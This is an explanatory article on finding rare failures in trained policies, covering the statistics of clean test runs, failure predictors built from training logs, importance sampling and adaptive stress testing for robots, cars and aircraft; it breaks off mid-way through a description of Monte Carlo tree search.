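# Searching for adversarial inputs on which trained policies fail

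## Why random testing misses rare failures

A policy is a trained rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For example, the software that drives a robotaxi takes in camera images and other sensor readings many times a second and outputs steering, braking and acceleration. A classifier does a narrower job and maps one input to one label, as when part of the car's software labels a shape at the kerb "pedestrian" or "lamp post". Testers run a policy in episodes, which are complete runs from a starting condition to an end, such as one taxi trip. A failure is an outcome that testers define as unacceptable before they begin, such as a crash for a car, a fall for a walking robot, a lost game for a game program or a wrong label for a classifier.

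A system can do very well on average and still fail badly on a few inputs. We can ask whether a failing input exists, how probable failure is when inputs come from a stated distribution (such as the trips that customers request in one city), or how much effort or money it would take to find a failure. The answers can differ widely, though people often treat these as one question. Imagine a car that stops at every stop sign except those bearing one odd pattern of stickers, which nobody has yet put on a sign. A failing input exists, but the failure probability in ordinary traffic, written p, is practically zero. A prankster who knows the pattern could trigger the failure for a few coins, but a tester who drives around town waiting for the pattern to turn up has practically no hope of finding it.

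Let f(x) be the chance that the policy fails from starting condition x. This chance can lie between 0 and 1 because other traffic or the policy's own randomness may decide the outcome. A failing input exists if f(x) is above zero for some x. The failure probability p is the average of f(x) over the stated distribution of starting conditions, so it can change with the distribution even if the policy stays the same. An adversary is any procedure, program or person that chooses inputs to cause failure, and the victim is the fixed system under attack. Search effort is the episodes, queries, computation, working time or money that a given adversary uses before it finds a failure.

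Human crash rates vary so much with the distribution of driving conditions that a rate means little unless those conditions are specified. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, publishes human benchmarks of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. To make the comparison with its own cars fair, the company counts only the types of road they use, leaves out freeways, and reweights each city's figure towards the districts where they drive most.

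### The arithmetic of clean runs

The standard way to estimate p is random testing, also called vanilla Monte Carlo, which means drawing inputs from the stated distribution, running the system on each and counting the failures. If the episodes are independent and p stays constant, the probability that n episodes all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly e^(−pn) for small p. The first failure takes an average of 1/p episodes to appear.

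A tester who runs 1/p episodes, the average wait for a failure, still has a 37% chance of seeing none. Running 2/p episodes lowers that chance to 14%, and running 3/p lowers it to 5%.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, encountered this problem when they trained five policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After roughly 275,000 episodes of training, the median policy fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Someone who tested it for 10,000 episodes would see no falls nine times out of ten. Testing it for as many episodes as it was trained would still leave an 8% chance of seeing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 test episodes, more than the policy was trained for.

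In practice the tester does not know p and has to reason backwards from the record. Suppose n episodes have produced no failure. The largest p that remains credible at 95% confidence is the one for which such a record would have had only a 5% chance, so

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) traces it to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, and describes it as very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations, for series of more than 30 patients.

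A thousand clean runs therefore bound the failure probability p only at 3/n, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For a taxi fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day, a 0.3% crash rate would mean thirty crashes daily. The runs give little evidence against lower rates that would still be dangerous. A single failure among the thousand raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.47%. The 95% means that if p were above 3/n, a test of this length would expose at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that p lies below 3/n, which can't be calculated without a prior belief about p.

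Random testing is practical for failures that are not very rare. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles, which found 1.28 crashes of any reported kind per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At the driverless rate, a crash occurs on average about every 780,000 miles, so 50 million miles include dozens of crashes, enough for a usable estimate.

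Rarer failures take far more testing to rule out. Uesato and colleagues consider a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Deploying a car that causes more than one accident per 100 million miles is then worse than not deploying it. By the rule of three, showing that the car meets this limit takes about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident, and if the driving software changes during that testing, the earlier miles may no longer count as evidence.

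*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths than American drivers, who were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show this at 95% confidence, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Even at 50% confidence, which car makers sometimes accept for components, the requirement is about 64 million miles, and at 99% it is over 420 million. If the true rate were 1.09 and the aim were to estimate it to within 20%, the test would have to run until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

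Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven the smaller distance. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. The published percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. This is enough to show a large improvement on human drivers, but the absolute rate is still uncertain, because three events in 271 million miles are compatible with rates from roughly 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock still seem right that test driving could not show that the cars were safe before release, since Waymo collected these miles while operating a taxi service.

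Aviation requires even more testing. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, and the total flying time of the world's jets at a little over 75 million hours a year. To confirm that collision rate by the rule of three, every jet in the world would have to fly for about 26 years without a collision.

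### The same argument for ordinary software

This arithmetic doesn't depend on machine learning, and software engineers had worked through its consequences by the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for life-critical computers: a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single test unit, or 114,000 years with ten, which was about as many as budgets usually allowed. A reliable estimate of the failure rate would require far more than one failure.

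The paper then considers ways around this, such as estimating reliability from the trend of improvement as engineers fix bugs, instead of measuring it directly. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 to under 0.001 as the programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the level required of a system that handles ten inputs a second. Reaching that level would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

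The gain from redundancy depends on separately written versions of a program failing independently. If three teams each write a version, the majority output is used, and each version fails independently on one input in a million, two versions fail together on about three inputs in 10^12. Testers cannot confirm independence at such rates because the joint failures are too rare to observe. Where experimenters could check, independence did not hold. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

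Littlewood and Strigini also put the basic problem in terms of belief. Take an observer who starts out in a particular kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Without strong prior confidence in a system, an observer who has seen it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t₀. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. Even odds of 10^9 further hours therefore require 10^9 failure-free hours of testing. An observer with strong prior confidence can do better, but the prediction then rests on that confidence rather than on the test. In one example, the goal is a median of 10^6 hours to failure and the test lasts 10^3 hours,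 so the observer has to believe in the 10^6 figure more or less from the outset.

A good development process is not enough to justify such a belief. If we again start from ignorance, and a method has succeeded in all n past projects, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 92%, which is far too low. A long history of debugging doesn't help much either, because debugging tends to remove the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running.

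The most serious objection to carrying this pessimism over to trained policies is that a simulator can run faster than the world. Butler and Finelli accepted the point in principle. A system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.3 years of testing where a flight controller needs a million years. They set the case aside because real-time systems do not work that way, but a policy in a simulator sometimes comes close. Looking back on their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test set-up is faithful and whether the check that separates passes from failures is right. Ten billion failure-free simulated miles bound the failure probability only in the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed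 out that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, although people often cite them for one; how far testing can go depends on the system and the budget.

### What an adversary may know and change

If waiting for failures to appear in random tests takes too much effort, the alternative is to search for them. The effort a search takes depends heavily on the resources available to the adversary.

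An adversary with white-box access has the policy's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. It can calculate how a slight change to each part of the input would shift the output, and use this to move step by step towards a failure. An adversary with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the results, which may be a full set of scores, a label alone or just the fact that a car crashed. Some adversaries have access in between, such as a developer who has kept records of how the policy failed during training.

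Adversaries also differ in what they may alter. Some may choose any input that the environment can produce, such as a robot's starting pose, the shape of a track or an opponent's moves in a board game. Uesato and colleagues let their adversary pick only starting conditions from the distribution on which the policy trained. Other adversaries change an ordinary input slightly, within a perturbation budget that caps the size of the change. Researchers on image classifiers mostly use this second kind because a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a change too small to see, so any other label is an error. If the adversary could use any picture, a person would have to label each one, whereas a simulator can check automatically whether a robot fell.

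The choice of search space affects what we learn from a failure. A starting pose that makes the robot fall belongs to the stated distribution, so it contributes at least slightly to the failure probability p. A picture with carefully calculated noise may have essentially no chance of arising by itself, in which case it shows that a failing input exists within the noise budget but adds essentially nothing to p. Whether such a failure matters depends on whether anyone has a reason to calculate the noise.

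Developers can also use failures for adversarial training, which means training a system on the failures that an adversary has found, in the hope that it will handle those inputs and others like them. Uesato and colleagues tried a hand-made version of this by training their simulated racing car on tracks with sharper bends than those in the test, and its failure probability fell about twentyfold. But a system trained on its failures does not always learn to handle similar inputs. The same researchers tried a simple adversary that replayed the starting conditions on which a policy had failed during training. It found no falls for one of the humanoids because the policy had learned to cope with those poses, though it still fell from others.

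A single crash proves that a failing input exists, however the adversary found it, provided that the simulator is trusted and failure was defined beforehand. An unsuccessful search shows only that one method found nothing within one budget. The replay adversary, for example, found no failures in a policy that did fall. In one respect, an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than plain random testing. A thousand random runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.3% on p, but the same result on inputs chosen by an adversary gives no such bound, because those inputs no longer follow the stated distribution. Importance sampling can restore an unbiased estimate of p by testing mostly on risky inputs and then reweighting the results. Ruling out failures over a whole set of inputs requires a certificate, which is either a proof that the set contains none or a statistical bound on their rate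 with a stated confidence.

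## Finding falls and crashes in a simulated humanoid and car

Random testing takes about 110,000 episodes to find one fall in the median humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Their search takes about 33 because it learns from the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the same policy. They also used those falls to estimate the failure probability p in far fewer episodes than random testing requires.

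The humanoid is a jointed body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and its task is to stay on its feet. Each episode begins from a standing pose and counts as a failure if the head sinks below 0.7 metres. The researchers collected about 60 million starting poses from successful runs of another trained humanoid, so that no starting pose would make a fall unavoidable. They also trained a car to drive alone around tracks in TORCS, a racing game. The starting condition for the car is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers, and an episode counts as a failure if the car hits a wall. They tested five trained policies for each task.

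### Learning where a policy is likely to fail

In each round of the search, the adversary picks a starting condition x, runs one episode and observes only whether the policy failed. It can use all earlier results to choose the next x, and it stops at the first failure. The search is evaluated by the average number of episodes it takes to find that failure.

An adversary that knew f(x), the chance that the policy fails from starting condition x, would find the x where f(x) is highest and run the policy from there until it failed. This takes 1/f(x) episodes on average, and no other strategy is faster. In practice nobody knows f, so Uesato and colleagues train a failure predictor, a model that estimates f(x) from the starting condition. Its estimate is written f̂(x).

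A good policy provides very little data for training such a predictor. Collecting 100 falls from the median humanoid would take about 11 million episodes. Standard methods for studying rare events, such as the cross-entropy method, usually deal with this scarcity by working towards failure through a series of near misses, which requires a continuous score of how close each run came to failing. Here, each episode yields only a pass or a fail, so a humanoid that nearly falls gets the same result as one that never wobbles.

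Uesato and colleagues used the training log instead. A policy fails much more often while it is still learning, and its developers have already run those episodes. Each record in the log holds the starting condition, the outcome, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the trainers were adding to the policy's actions to make it explore. The predictor learns to estimate the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the noise level. The researchers discarded the beginning of training, when the policy fails very often, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car. Researchers have since tried a similar idea with weakened copies of language models.

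To see why weaker policies can help, suppose for simplicity that the chance of failure is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the policy. A policy that fails 1,000 times as often then gives 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn which starts are hard. The predictor's estimate of the finished policy's weakness may be far off, but this error scales every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of the starts doesn't change.

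The search itself is short:

1. Draw n starting conditions from the stated distribution.
2. Compute f̂(x) for each, which takes almost no time compared with an episode.
3. Run the policy from the start with the highest f̂(x).
4. If the policy passes, draw a new batch and repeat.

The search draws fresh batches of starts instead of maximizing f̂(x) over all possible starts, because that maximum can be hard to find and may lie where the predictor is wrong. Each batch contains different starts, so the search does not get stuck on one bad estimate.

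Suppose that 1% of starts fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail. The overall failure probability is then p = 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^−4, so random testing takes 10,000 episodes on average to find a failure. A perfect predictor that always picks a risky start reduces the average to 100, which is the minimum because even risky starts fail only 1% of the time. To reach that minimum, the predictor must choose from batches large enough to contain a risky start. Almost every batch of 1,000 contains one, but only 9.6% of batches of ten do, so using batches of ten raises the average to about 1,050 episodes.

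Uesato and colleagues used batches of 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses. For the search, the table gives medians over the five policies. For the estimates of p, which the next part explains, it gives the number of episodes needed for 95% confidence.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
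| Episodes to estimate p within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate p within a factor of 3, failure predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of at least 65 for each car policy and at least 2,100 for each humanoid policy. The time savings were smaller because the predictor takes time to train. For the median humanoid policy, random testing needed 77 hours to find a fall, while the search needed 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor, making the search 61 times faster overall. For the car, it was 27 times faster.

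The batch size limits how well any predictor could do. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, running all 10,000 poses in a batch would produce about 0.09 falls on average. Even with a perfect ranking, the top-ranked pose would therefore lead to a fall at most about 9% of the time, so finding a fall must take at least about 11 episodes. The measured median of 33 is about three times that minimum. The median rose to 173 episodes with batches of 1,000 poses and fell to 11 with batches of 100,000.

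These episode counts exclude the training that produced the log. A developer already has the log, but an outsider who can only run the finished humanoid does not, and may have to test at random. Finding a failure in the same policy, with the same p, can therefore take 33 episodes with the log or 110,000 without it.

### Estimating the failure probability

Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate p from tests on risky starts. Let d(x) be the density of starting conditions in the stated distribution, and suppose the tester draws starts from another density, q(x), that favours risky ones. Each failure has a weight of d(x)/q(x), so a failure from a start drawn ten times too often counts a tenth as much. The average of these weighted outcomes equals p in expectation for any q that covers every start from which the policy can fail.

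The choice of q affects how widely the estimates scatter. Their variance depends on the integral of d(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all starts, and the density that makes this as small as possible is

q(x) ∝ √f(x) · d(x).

Sampling in proportion to f(x) itself is the right choice when every start either always fails or never does. When failure depends partly on chance, it too rarely picks starts that fail only occasionally. Suppose 1% of starts always fail and another 1% fail one time in a hundred. Sampling in proportion to f picks the second group a hundredth as often as the first, while sampling in proportion to the square root of f picks it a tenth as often and gives about a fifth of the variance.

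Since the tester doesn't know f, the method uses f̂. The tester draws a start x from the stated distribution, keeps it with probability √f̂(x), and otherwise discards it without running an episode. Each failure counts as 1/√f̂(x). The tester then multiplies the total by the average of √f̂(x) over many draws from the stated distribution and divides by the number of episodes run.

In the worked example, √f(x) is 0.1 for the risky starts and zero for the others, so its average over all starts is 0.001. With a perfect predictor, all 1,000 episodes would begin from risky starts, and about ten would fail. Each failure counts as 10, which gives a total of 100. Multiplying this total by 0.001 and dividing by the 1,000 episodes gives 10^−4, the correct value of p. The variance is about 100 times lower than for random testing, so these 1,000 episodes are about as informative as 100,000 random ones.

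Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needs for its estimate to land between p/3 and 3p at least 95% of the time. The predictor reduced this number 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid. These gains are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a search can succeed by finding only one kind of failure, while estimating p requires accounting for every kind.

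This makes estimation more vulnerable to a bad predictor. Suppose that in the worked example the predictor gave half of the risky starts a score close to zero. The tester would almost never run them, so nearly all the estimates would agree with one another at about half the true p. The estimates would still average out to p, but only because very rarely one of the neglected starts would be run, fail, and enter the total with an enormous weight. If the predictor scored those starts at exactly zero, the tester would never run them, and even the average would be wrong.

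Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictors covered all the important failures, since the estimates would otherwise have varied far more. They could check this because they had also measured the failure probability p directly, using 20 million random episodes for the humanoid. Someone who uses the predictors because random testing takes too many episodes would not have that measurement for comparison.

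Three things offer some protection against a bad predictor. A predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. The humanoid experiments also used a predictor that compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in the log and gives a higher estimate when none of them is very similar. A tester can also run random testing alongside the predictor and use the random tests' result if they find several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. If half of n episodes are random and all of those pass, a version of the 3/n rule still holds, and p is below 6/n with 95% confidence, however bad the predictor is.

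### Choosing the safest version of a policy

Training produces many versions of a policy, and a developer has to choose one to release. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid policy at regular intervals, leaving out the earliest ones. They tried to rank these by random testing, using 500,000 episodes in total, more than training had used. But 36 of the 50 never fell during the test, so they couldn't use its results to tell those 36 apart.

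Choosing the last version would not have solved the problem, because robustness did not rise steadily during training. The researchers measured each version over 160,000 random episodes, which took 231 days of processor time in total, and found that later versions sometimes fell more often than earlier ones. Average reward usually improves more or less steadily, but falls had become so rare that training provided little data for learning to avoid them.

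In a workshop version of the paper, Uesato and colleagues report how often the selected humanoids fell. In the median of five trials, the version chosen by random testing fell once in 30,000 episodes, while the version chosen using the predictor-based estimate fell once in 100,000. The final version fell once in 50,000, so a developer who relied on random testing would typically have done worse than one who released the final version without testing.

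The researchers also used this procedure to pick the humanoids for their search experiments. The 33-episode result therefore comes from the versions the predictor had rated safest, which should have made their falls harder for the same predictor to find.

### Do weak and strong policies fail from the same starts?

The approach depends on the finished policy failing in ways that resemble the failures in the log. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be enough if the finished policy's failures were nothing like the logged ones. Their results suggest that the resemblance was strong for the humanoid and the car, since the predictor did better than random testing, which it would not have done if it had learned nothing relevant.

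Results from the adversary that replays training failures show that the resemblance does not extend to every individual start. For the median humanoid, this adversary found a fall after 10,000 episodes, eleven times faster than random testing but 300 times slower than the predictor. One humanoid had learned to handle all its recorded failures, so the adversary had to switch to random testing and needed 220,000 episodes in all, more than random testing alone needed for any of the five. It found no crashes for the cars. They had trained on sharper bends, so fewer than 20 of the recorded crashes had happened on tracks that could occur in the test, and the finished cars handled all of those.

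Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption more directly in *DreamTest*, using three simulated tasks: parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright and steering a small car by camera. For each task, they ran thousands of starting conditions from the training log again with the finished policy. The outcome changed for 2.0% of the parking layouts, 7.9% of the humanoid poses and 10.0% of the roads.

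Those percentages look reassuring mainly because most starts pass both times. The published counts imply that the finished policy passed on about 60% of the recorded failures in parking and in the humanoid task, and on nearly 40% of those in driving. Even so, an earlier failure strongly predicted a later one. A parking layout that had failed in training was more than 80 times as likely to fail with the finished policy as one that had passed, and in the other two tasks the ratio was about ten.

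More than half of the finished humanoid's falls in this check came from poses recorded as passes. A replay adversary misses these falls, but a predictor may catch them if the poses resemble ones that did fail.

Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because the humanoid and driving simulators are partly random and the researchers ran each start only once. A bigger limitation is that even the finished policies were fairly poor. They failed on 1.4% to 12.8% of starts, whereas the median humanoid of Uesato and colleagues fell in less than 0.001% of episodes. The failures that remain once a policy has learned to handle all the common dangers might be of a different kind, and most of the evidence that they aren't comes from the original study.

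Other evidence comes from agents that had to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes that would defeat agents whose average performance matched that of humans. They found mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all, some of them surprisingly simple. Mazes that defeated one agent were often hard for others too, even those with very different architectures. If separately built agents share weaknesses, successive versions of one agent plausibly do too.

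The maze search used no predictor. It made small changes to a maze and ran the agent after each one to see whether the agent did worse. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) point out in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* that this takes too much computation when episodes take longer to simulate. They also note that the search could produce mazes that would never have appeared in training. Such mazes contribute nothing to p for the training distribution.

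### Editing starts instead of only ranking them

Biagiola and Tonella developed the failure predictor into a testing tool, Indago. The earlier method draws starts at random and picks the one with the highest score, whereas Indago edits a start to raise its score. It finds the parameter that most influences the prediction, changes it, and keeps the change if the predicted chance of failure goes up. In a parking task, for example, it might turn the car to face away from its space. The tool runs the policy only after it finishes editing.

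Indago can begin its search from random starts or from failures in the training log. It searches either by hill climbing, which improves one start step by step, or with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of starts and repeatedly mixes and alters the best of them. Biagiola and Tonella used each method to propose 100 starts for a parking car, a walking humanoid and a car on a winding road. The table shows how many of the 100 made the policy fail, averaged over ten repetitions. The Indago rows are for searches that began from training failures.

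| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Draw and rank, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago with hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The advantage of editing depends on the task. A parking layout consists mostly of simple choices, such as which spaces are occupied, and a computer can generate and score many layouts in the five seconds allowed for each proposal. The humanoid's pose has 47 continuous parameters, so random draws rarely find a bad combination. Roads must follow strict rules, such as not crossing themselves, so altering a valid road is quicker than generating a new one.

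The humanoid and driving simulators are partly random, so the researchers ran each proposed start ten times and counted it only if the policy failed in more than half the runs. This makes the results more reliable, but it excludes starts from which the policy fails one time in five or one in thirty, the kind that the original search found in its much stronger policies.

Replaying old failures triggered 31 failures in parking, more than any version of Indago, and 13 in driving, but only one for the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella then trained new policies under easier conditions so that few recorded failures would carry over. With these policies, replay triggered one failure in parking, one for the humanoid and two in driving.

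Indago still worked on the new policies, especially after the researchers trained its predictor on how close each episode had come to failure instead of on pass or fail. They measured this by, for example, how low the humanoid had sunk or how far the car had strayed from the middle of the road. Indago then found three failures in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving. Near misses can therefore replace some of the missing failures if the tester knows how to measure them. The change made no difference in parking, where the researchers used the length of the episode as the measure. A long episode may only mean that the car began far from its space.

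Biagiola and Tonella also checked that the policies could succeed from these starting conditions. They trained the policies further on the failures that each method had found, and the policies learned to handle all of them. The failures were therefore real weaknesses that training could correct. The retrained policies may not fail less often overall, though, since they could have become worse in other situations.

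### Counting new and different failures

A search can find many failures that all reflect the same mistake. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures, but they led to very similar crashes. On a scale from zero (all failures are one type of crash) to 100 (failures are spread evenly over all types), it scored 13, while hill climbing scored 87 with only 11 failures. A developer may therefore learn more about what to fix from hill climbing's failures.

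*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses this with Indago-Nexus, which extends Indago to search for starts that are both likely to fail and different from one another. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, makes a smaller change, replacing Indago's predictor with a Bayesian neural network, which represents the uncertainty in its predictions. With this predictor, Indago found 27.8% more failures in the parking task, although the predictor was not significantly better on the usual overall classification measures.

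Xu and colleagues found that failure counts can also be misleading because a search that starts from recorded failures may return them unchanged. In one of their driving tests, a genetic algorithm proposed 50 roads, of which about 37 led to failures, but 33 of those were exact copies of roads in the training log. They therefore counted only failures that were not already in the log, which earlier comparisons had not done.

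Their tool, DreamTest, uses more of the log than its predecessors did. Indago's predictor learns only from starting conditions and outcomes, while DreamTest also learns from what happened at each step and builds a model of how the simulated world and the policy behave. For each new starting condition, it plays out several episodes inside this model and averages the predicted chances of failure. This takes about a hundredth of a second per starting condition, even with ten separately trained models, whereas a run in the real simulator can take tens of seconds.

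The step-by-step prediction helped most where the outcome depended on a long series of actions. Xu and colleagues measured how well the tool ranked failures above passes, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking gets a score equal to the failure rate. Without the imaginary episodes, the score for driving fell from 0.39 to 0.18. The score for the humanoid barely changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid will fall.

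With a limit of 50 simulator runs per method, the best version of DreamTest found on average 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best combinations of older predictors and search methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. In parking, random testing found 0.5 and Indago-Nexus, which the researchers could test only on that task, found 5.7.

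With DreamTest as the predictor, the simple procedure from 2018 (here, drawing 3,000 starts and running the highest-ranked ones) was clearly the best method in driving and as good as any for the humanoid. Editing was better only in parking. In driving, the more elaborate searches used much of their budget on failures that were already in the log.

Xu and colleagues use DreamTest's scores only to rank inputs, not to estimate p. They train DreamTest on data in which failures are more common than in the log, so its scores need not match the true probabilities. Indago's evaluation counts failures and measures their variety. Neither tool has an equivalent of the importance sampling in the 2018 work, which connects a search to the actual rate of failure.

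### Testing without a training log

Testers without a log can still search for starts where the policy earns a low reward, but this works badly for a strong policy. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. Every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which starts came close to failure.

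Prior Random Testing instead uses what people already know about the task. For each parameter, the tester names the value that should make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed for the cart. The method tries these values early, then places each further test in a wide gap between earlier ones. It spreads the tests out because a policy sometimes handles a hard case and fails an easier one.

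Lin and colleagues found two main patterns of failing starts. Some filled a solid block of the input space, often where the task was hardest, and the method found these quickly by using the tester's prior knowledge. Others were isolated points, which only an even spread of tests was likely to find. The method needed less than half as much testing as random testing to find the first failure. This gain is much smaller than the thousandfold reduction for the humanoid, but the policies and tasks were different, and this method needs no records from training.

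Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) report in *Gimitest* that no single mature tool covered the main kinds of testing for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train all the policies in this section. Their open-source framework lets testers change the starting conditions, the physics or the policy's observations in several common simulators and record the results in one format.

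Another option is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning. In *RoboFail* (2024), Sagar and Senanayake train one to change the scene around a simulated robot arm, for instance by altering the colour of the table or of the cube that the arm must handle. The adversary gets a large reward whenever the arm fails, so it gradually learns which changes most often make it fail. Sagar and Senanayake interpret the adversary's preference for each change as the probability that the arm will fail in that scene. But these preferences always add up to one across all possible changes, so they could be the same for an arm that almost never fails and an arm that almost always fails. They can be used to rank an arm's weaknesses, but they do not measure how often it fails.

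## Finding likely accidents in aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving

The adversary of Uesato and colleagues chooses only the starting condition of an episode. This works for a humanoid, whose starting pose largely determines whether it falls, but many collisions depend on what happens after the start. For example, two aircraft on safe courses may come too close because one pilot turns at the wrong moment. To find such accidents, an adversary has to choose events throughout the episode.

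### The most likely path to failure

An adversary with this much freedom can make almost any vehicle crash, for example by having an oncoming car swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes a method that looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

The method needs a simulator that contains the system under test and its environment. At each time step, the environment produces a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind, a pilot's turn or an error in a sensor reading. In random testing, the simulator draws x from a distribution p(x | s), where s is the simulation's current state. In adaptive stress testing, a second learner chooses x instead. It searches for the most probable path that ends in failure, where the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of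 its disturbances under p.

Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so the method turns the product into a sum by taking logarithms. The learner receives

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance along the way,
- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the episode ends in failure,
- −d if the episode ends without failure, where d measures how far it was from one, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft.

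A path that ends in failure therefore earns R_E plus the logarithm of its probability. A disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100 lowers the reward by 4.6 points and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 lowers it by 9.2, the same as two 1-in-100 disturbances. If the gap between R_E and −d is large enough, any failure earns more than any pass, so the reward favors finding a failure first and then looking for more probable ones. Early in the search, the distance d guides the learner toward failure by giving closer misses a higher reward. Testers who have no such measure can use a large fixed penalty, but the search then takes longer.

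*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 11.2 metres per second from 35 metres away. The learner controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The paper also points out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. But this limit applies to single paths and not to the failure probability p. If a million different paths to a crash each have a probability of one in a billion, p is one in a thousand. The search can also get stuck on a path that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall, and then even the limit on single paths is wrong.

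### Searching through random seeds

If the simulator exposes its state, standard reinforcement learning can train a policy that maps each state to a disturbance, but many simulators don't expose it. The aircraft software that Lee and colleagues tested, for example, was a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't access.

The solution uses the simulator's random number generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. The learner picks a seed at each time step, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance and outputs the disturbance's probability. The learner has no access to the state, but it can return to any earlier point by restarting the simulator and replaying the same seeds.

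Lee and colleagues search the possible sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game programs use to choose moves. Each round runs one episode:

1. Follow the tree of seeds tried so far. At each point, take the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c is a constant.
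2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the episode with random seeds.
3. Update the averages along the path, and save the whole path if it has earned the highest reward so far.

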